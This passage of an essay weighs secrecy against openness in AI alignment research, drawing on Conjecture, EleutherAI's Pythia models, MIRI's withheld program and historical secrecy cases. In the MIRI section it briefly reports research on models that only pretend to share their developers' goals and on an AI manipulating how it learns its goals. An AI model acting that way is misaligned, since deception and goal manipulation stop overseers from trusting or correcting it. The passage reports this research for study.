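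Support of this kind could make secrets safer even though more people would know them. If each person is 95% likely to keep a secret, as Conjecture assumes, five people have a 77% chance of all keeping it, and adding a sixth lowers this to 74%. But if the sixth person's support raised everyone's reliability from 95% to just under 96%, the chance would return to 77%. The risk added by the sixth person is probably even smaller than this, because someone who knows only the outline of a project can't leak its code.

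Conjecture also hoped that a written policy would relieve some stress. An employee who can say she is following the company's rules doesn't have to invent an excuse each time she refuses to answer a friend's question, and is less likely to seem rude or self-important. Conjecture planned to ask the whole staff every quarter what was working and what wasn't, but it didn't report how employees felt after living under the policy. Its warnings are therefore good evidence of how its leaders expected secrecy to affect people, but much weaker evidence of the actual effects.

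## Effects on cumulative progress in the field

Alignment researchers can test or extend a result only if they can see it, and many experiments also require the model or data behind it. EleutherAI has released models and data for years. The research program that MIRI withheld gave other researchers very little to work with, although outsiders can't tell how much of the withheld work would have been useful.

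### Finding patterns inside Pythia

Interpretability researchers want to know what each part of a network does, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in two of EleutherAI's Pythia models.

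They recorded the models' internal activity on ordinary text. In the smaller model, the activity at each point is a list of 512 numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of patterns and approximates each list by adding a few of them together. Its training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where x is the original list, x̂ is the approximation, and c contains the strength of each pattern. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes using many patterns, so a larger α makes the autoencoder use fewer.

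The researchers judged the patterns by having a language model describe what each one responded to, then use the description to predict the pattern's activity on new text. These predictions were much better than those for neurons or for patterns from older methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. One pattern responded to certain apostrophes, and removing it made Pythia less likely to predict an "s" next.

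The team also gave Pythia a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, whom the model should predict is "Bob". The researchers shifted the prediction toward Vanessa by copying patterns from a version of the sentence that named her instead. This took fewer and smaller changes than an older method required.

Cunningham and colleagues had to record millions of lists of numbers from inside a model and then change some of those numbers while the model was running, which they could not have done just by sending prompts to a closed model.

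Their method also came from public work, a 2022 Alignment Forum post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. Anthropic published research on the same approach in October 2023, a month after Cunningham's team, and extended it to its Claude 3 Sonnet model in May 2024, according to the references in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). Anthropic had its own models and didn't need Pythia. But three of the five members of Cunningham's team listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and without an open model the team would probably have had to train one itself.

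Later researchers could look for flaws in the method as well as extend it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites both the 2022 post and the 2023 paper. It also cites a 2024 paper on "absorption", in which a general pattern sometimes fails to respond because a more specific one responds instead, and a 2025 paper on whether sparse autoencoders are useful.

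Open models can also show when an interpretability method is misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a technique that matches a network's internal activity to the steps of an algorithm researchers think it follows. One test applied the technique to a small, untrained Pythia model, using sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The match was poor for thousands of fitting steps, then suddenly became good. A good match therefore isn't enough to show that a model uses the algorithm. Developers of commercial models rarely offer customers an untrained copy for this kind of check.

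### Studying how models learn

Researchers have used Pythia most distinctively to study training itself. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tested Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds per size, at 20 points in training, for a total of 1,000 snapshots. Different models went through similar phases. The researchers could not have learned from one finished model whether a phase was typical or an accident of one training run. They knew of a problem with the numerical precision used to train Pythia, so they ran the models at higher precision.

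Another study needed the training data in its original order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sampled passages that Pythia models were trained on between one checkpoint and the next, and estimated how much they contributed to what the models learned. By comparing several training runs, it could separate the effect of the data's order from that of the random starting weights. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, had invited similar research into how training data leads to new abilities.

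Researchers still use Pythia, but it is no longer the only option. *Logic Before Language* (2026) credits both Pythia and OLMo, a newer open family of models, with letting researchers follow a model's development instead of testing only the final version. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) ran its main experiments on Pythia and used an OLMo model to check them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026) compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

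Pythia's age is a growing limitation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) calls Pythia an earlier generation and leaves out its smallest models because they performed poorly. Most of this research is also about how language models work in general. It may help alignment researchers understand how deception develops, but they can't learn much about deception in the strongest systems from a model too weak to deceive anyone convincingly.

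### What the usage counts measure

In November 2026, EleutherAI reported on its website that people had downloaded its models more than 100 million times and that its research had led to more than 200 papers. The download figure covers all of its models, not just Pythia, and one laboratory can download the same model many times. The number of papers is a better measure of EleutherAI's own output than of what others built on its releases.

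Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, thought download counts were hard to connect to effects on research, so they read papers instead. They looked for papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, and found 242 that required access to a model's weights. For comparison, they examined 137 papers that used closed models. In almost all of those, researchers only prompted the model and studied its answers.

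One study sorted research on AI models into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the model's weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two more, retraining a model for a new purpose and examining its internals, usually required the weights too. Closed models also make experiments harder to repeat, because the company can withdraw the version that the original researchers tested.

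The sample didn't include Pythia and favored widely cited papers about popular models, so it can't show how much research depends on EleutherAI. But it is good evidence that researchers with only a closed model can't do many common kinds of experiment.

### MIRI's public and withheld research

MIRI's public papers from 2019 and 2020 gave others specific ideas to extend or criticize. After "Risks from Learned Optimization" warned that training might produce a model with the wrong goals, Mark Xu wrote about whether the standard training method would produce models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the original paper, clarified its terms in a later publication.

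Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism were much more abstract, but outsiders could still examine them. Scott Garrabrant ended his series on Cartesian frames by suggesting problems for others to work on. Vanessa Kosoy thought infra-Bayesianism would let researchers apply learning theory to many problems that had seemed out of reach. A mathematician could check her proofs or show that the theory failed on one of those problems.

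Publishing also made collaboration easier. Stuart Armstrong, a research associate at MIRI, worked with three DeepMind researchers on a paper about how an AI system can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. If MIRI had treated that work as secret, it would have had to trust employees of a leading AI company not to disclose it.

These examples come from MIRI's own review of 2020, and some of the people involved were close to the organization; Hubinger, for instance, was mentoring Xu. The review is therefore better evidence that others could build on the public research than that many people did.

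MIRI disclosed the general aim of its main private program and that the program had largely failed. This is somewhat useful, because anyone hoping to replace gradient descent knows that a capable team tried for about three years and lost confidence. But MIRI's leaders didn't know why the program had failed. If the theory was wrong, other researchers should avoid it, but if the execution was poor, a better team might succeed. An outsider who could read the code and notes might have worked out which it was.

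### Whether anyone repeated the same mistakes

No one is publicly known to have duplicated MIRI's withheld research. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a researcher who repeated a secret failure probably wouldn't realize it. However, few people were likely to try the same research, because MIRI's approach was unusual and in 2020 its leaders were pessimistic about most of the ideas popular elsewhere.

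Researchers duplicate each other's work in open fields too. Cunningham's team and Anthropic published very similar research within a month of each other, so they must have been working on it at the same time. Some of that effort was probably redundant, but the two results also supported each other. When a second team unknowingly repeats a secret project, nobody can compare the results.

A rough calculation shows when a failed project is worth writing up. Suppose the write-up would take three person-months and could save another team five person-years. It breaks even if there is a 5% chance that another team would otherwise repeat the project and would read the write-up in time. MIRI's program involved a large staff over several years, so a second attempt might waste far more than five person-years. A short account could therefore be worthwhile even if a second attempt was unlikely, provided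 the account didn't reveal anything dangerous.

Researchers can also leave a record without writing a paper. Newcomers to EleutherAI can search years of discussion in its public channels to see what others tried. Phang and colleagues thought this made it much easier to join a project. Their example was a publicly shared program for generating images from text, which others quickly modified and improved. The openness that helps alignment researchers build on each other's work therefore also helps people improve AI capabilities.

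### Secret inventions in the Second World War

Among secrecy policies whose effects have been measured, the closest parallel to MIRI's applied to American patent applications. From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defense. It issued more than 11,000 such orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945. Secrecy could therefore last five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from mid-1945.

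In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy lasted. Among inventors outside the government's war research program, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The gap came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. This suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but didn't cause people to forget the originals permanently.

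Companies that received many of the orders were more likely to stop patenting in the fields concerned, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government research contracts. This finding applies less well to MIRI, which chose its own secrecy and depended on donations instead of sales.

The secrecy seems to have worked, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This is encouraging for an alignment organization that withholds a dangerous result, but the same secrecy also slows follow-up work on useful results. Gross's citation counts can't be used to distinguish between the two kinds of follow-up.

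His results may understate the harm to alignment research because inventors had decades after the war to catch up. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, alignment researchers may never make up a delay of three or four years, and MIRI set no date for releasing its work. However, patent records omit much of what happened during the war, since the patent office began printing citations only in 1947.

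Gross found no detectable loss of citations for inventions by the government's research contractors. The contractors could ask for permission to share a secret with reliable people who needed it, and this limited sharing may have prevented some of the damage from secrecy. That is encouraging for closed groups that want to exchange results privately. But the contractors also had a government customer and a common program to work on, which might explain the result just as well.

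### Restricted access to genes and mice

Restrictions on using information can slow research even when anyone can see it. In 2001, the company Celera published a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project hadn't yet sequenced. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but companies that wanted to develop products had to negotiate a license. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

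Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. Her cleanest test compared genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene didn't predict which group it was in, so the extra year was close to random. The second group soon had as many new papers each year as the first, but knowledge of how its genes affect people's traits remained behind. The data were consistent with permanently losing one year of research for each additional year of restrictions.

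Celera let people see its data, so its case is more like that of a company that lets researchers use its model under restrictive terms, and is a poor match for MIRI's secrecy. The case suggests that even fairly mild restrictions can have lasting effects on a field.

Laboratory mice are a closer parallel to Pythia. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of genetically engineering them. Papers had already described the mice, but researchers had to obtain costly licenses and report their progress to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999, DuPont agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to let academics use the mice after filling out a one-page form and paying a small fee.

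*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) followed the papers that had introduced 2,171 kinds of engineered mice, including 130 covered by the agreements. Annual citations to the papers on those 130 rose by 30% compared with papers on the other mice. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the paper before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had rose by 13%, which was not statistically reliable. The published version (2016) also found that research became more varied and that scientists didn't create fewer new mice.

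Reading a paper about a language model, like reading one about an engineered mouse, is no substitute for having the subject itself to work with. The large gain among newcomers also fits EleutherAI's hope that open models would let more people join the field. But most research on engineered mice doesn't make a dangerous technology more powerful, so a 30% increase in follow-up work is easier to welcome there than in AI.

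### What closed groups can contribute

Publishing an idea early can lead many people to work on it before anyone knows its weaknesses. Sparse autoencoders may be an example, since researchers were still debating their usefulness years after the first results. But critics could find those weaknesses only because the method was public. The mouse study also suggests that openness leads people to try a wider range of ideas. An early idea is most likely to mislead when its authors publish it without the evidence others need to test it.

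Writing also takes time away from research. Even EleutherAI publishes some findings on its blog instead of in formal papers, and a small group in a hurry might reasonably do the same.

Closed groups can also make advances that they later share. Celera formed in May 1998 and published its draft genome less than three years later. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera for the change. Williams's estimate covers only the harm from Celera's restrictions. If the company's arrival sped up sequencing overall, the world may still have gained from it.

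MIRI's private program could likewise have been worthwhile even though openness would have helped other researchers more. Nate Soares argued that secrecy let MIRI do research it would otherwise have done more slowly or avoided. Unlike MIRI, Celera disclosed its data, and the public project soon made all of Celera's genes freely available. Other researchers have had no similar chance to build on MIRI's private work.

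### Why hidden and published work are hard to compare

Organizations don't choose at random what to hide. The wartime patent office picked inventions it thought were important, and later patents cited these more than 1.5 times as often as typical ones from the same field and year. Because of this selection, the higher citation rate doesn't show that secrecy makes inventions more influential, so Gross compared longer and shorter periods of secrecy.

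In the genome study, selection biased the estimate in the opposite direction. The public project had already sequenced many of the most medically valuable genes, so Celera's were less promising on average. In a simple comparison, Celera's restrictions appeared to reduce later work by 33–40%. Controlling for earlier interest in each gene lowered the estimate to 20–30%.

Any comparison of MIRI's papers with its private program is biased, because MIRI kept secret the research its leaders were most excited about, which was also unusually ambitious. That research might well have failed even if it had been public, and the published theories might have done just as well if MIRI had kept them private for a few years. EleutherAI's record has a similar bias, because it released only models weaker than the best private ones. The apparent safety of those releases is weak evidence of what would happen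 if it released a stronger model.

An alignment organization could measure the effect more directly by choosing results it considers safe, publishing a random half immediately and the rest a year later, and counting how often other people build on each group. But Williams compared 1,682 genes and Murray and colleagues compared 2,171 mice, so an organization with 20 suitable results a year would probably need decades to detect an effect as small as the ones they found.
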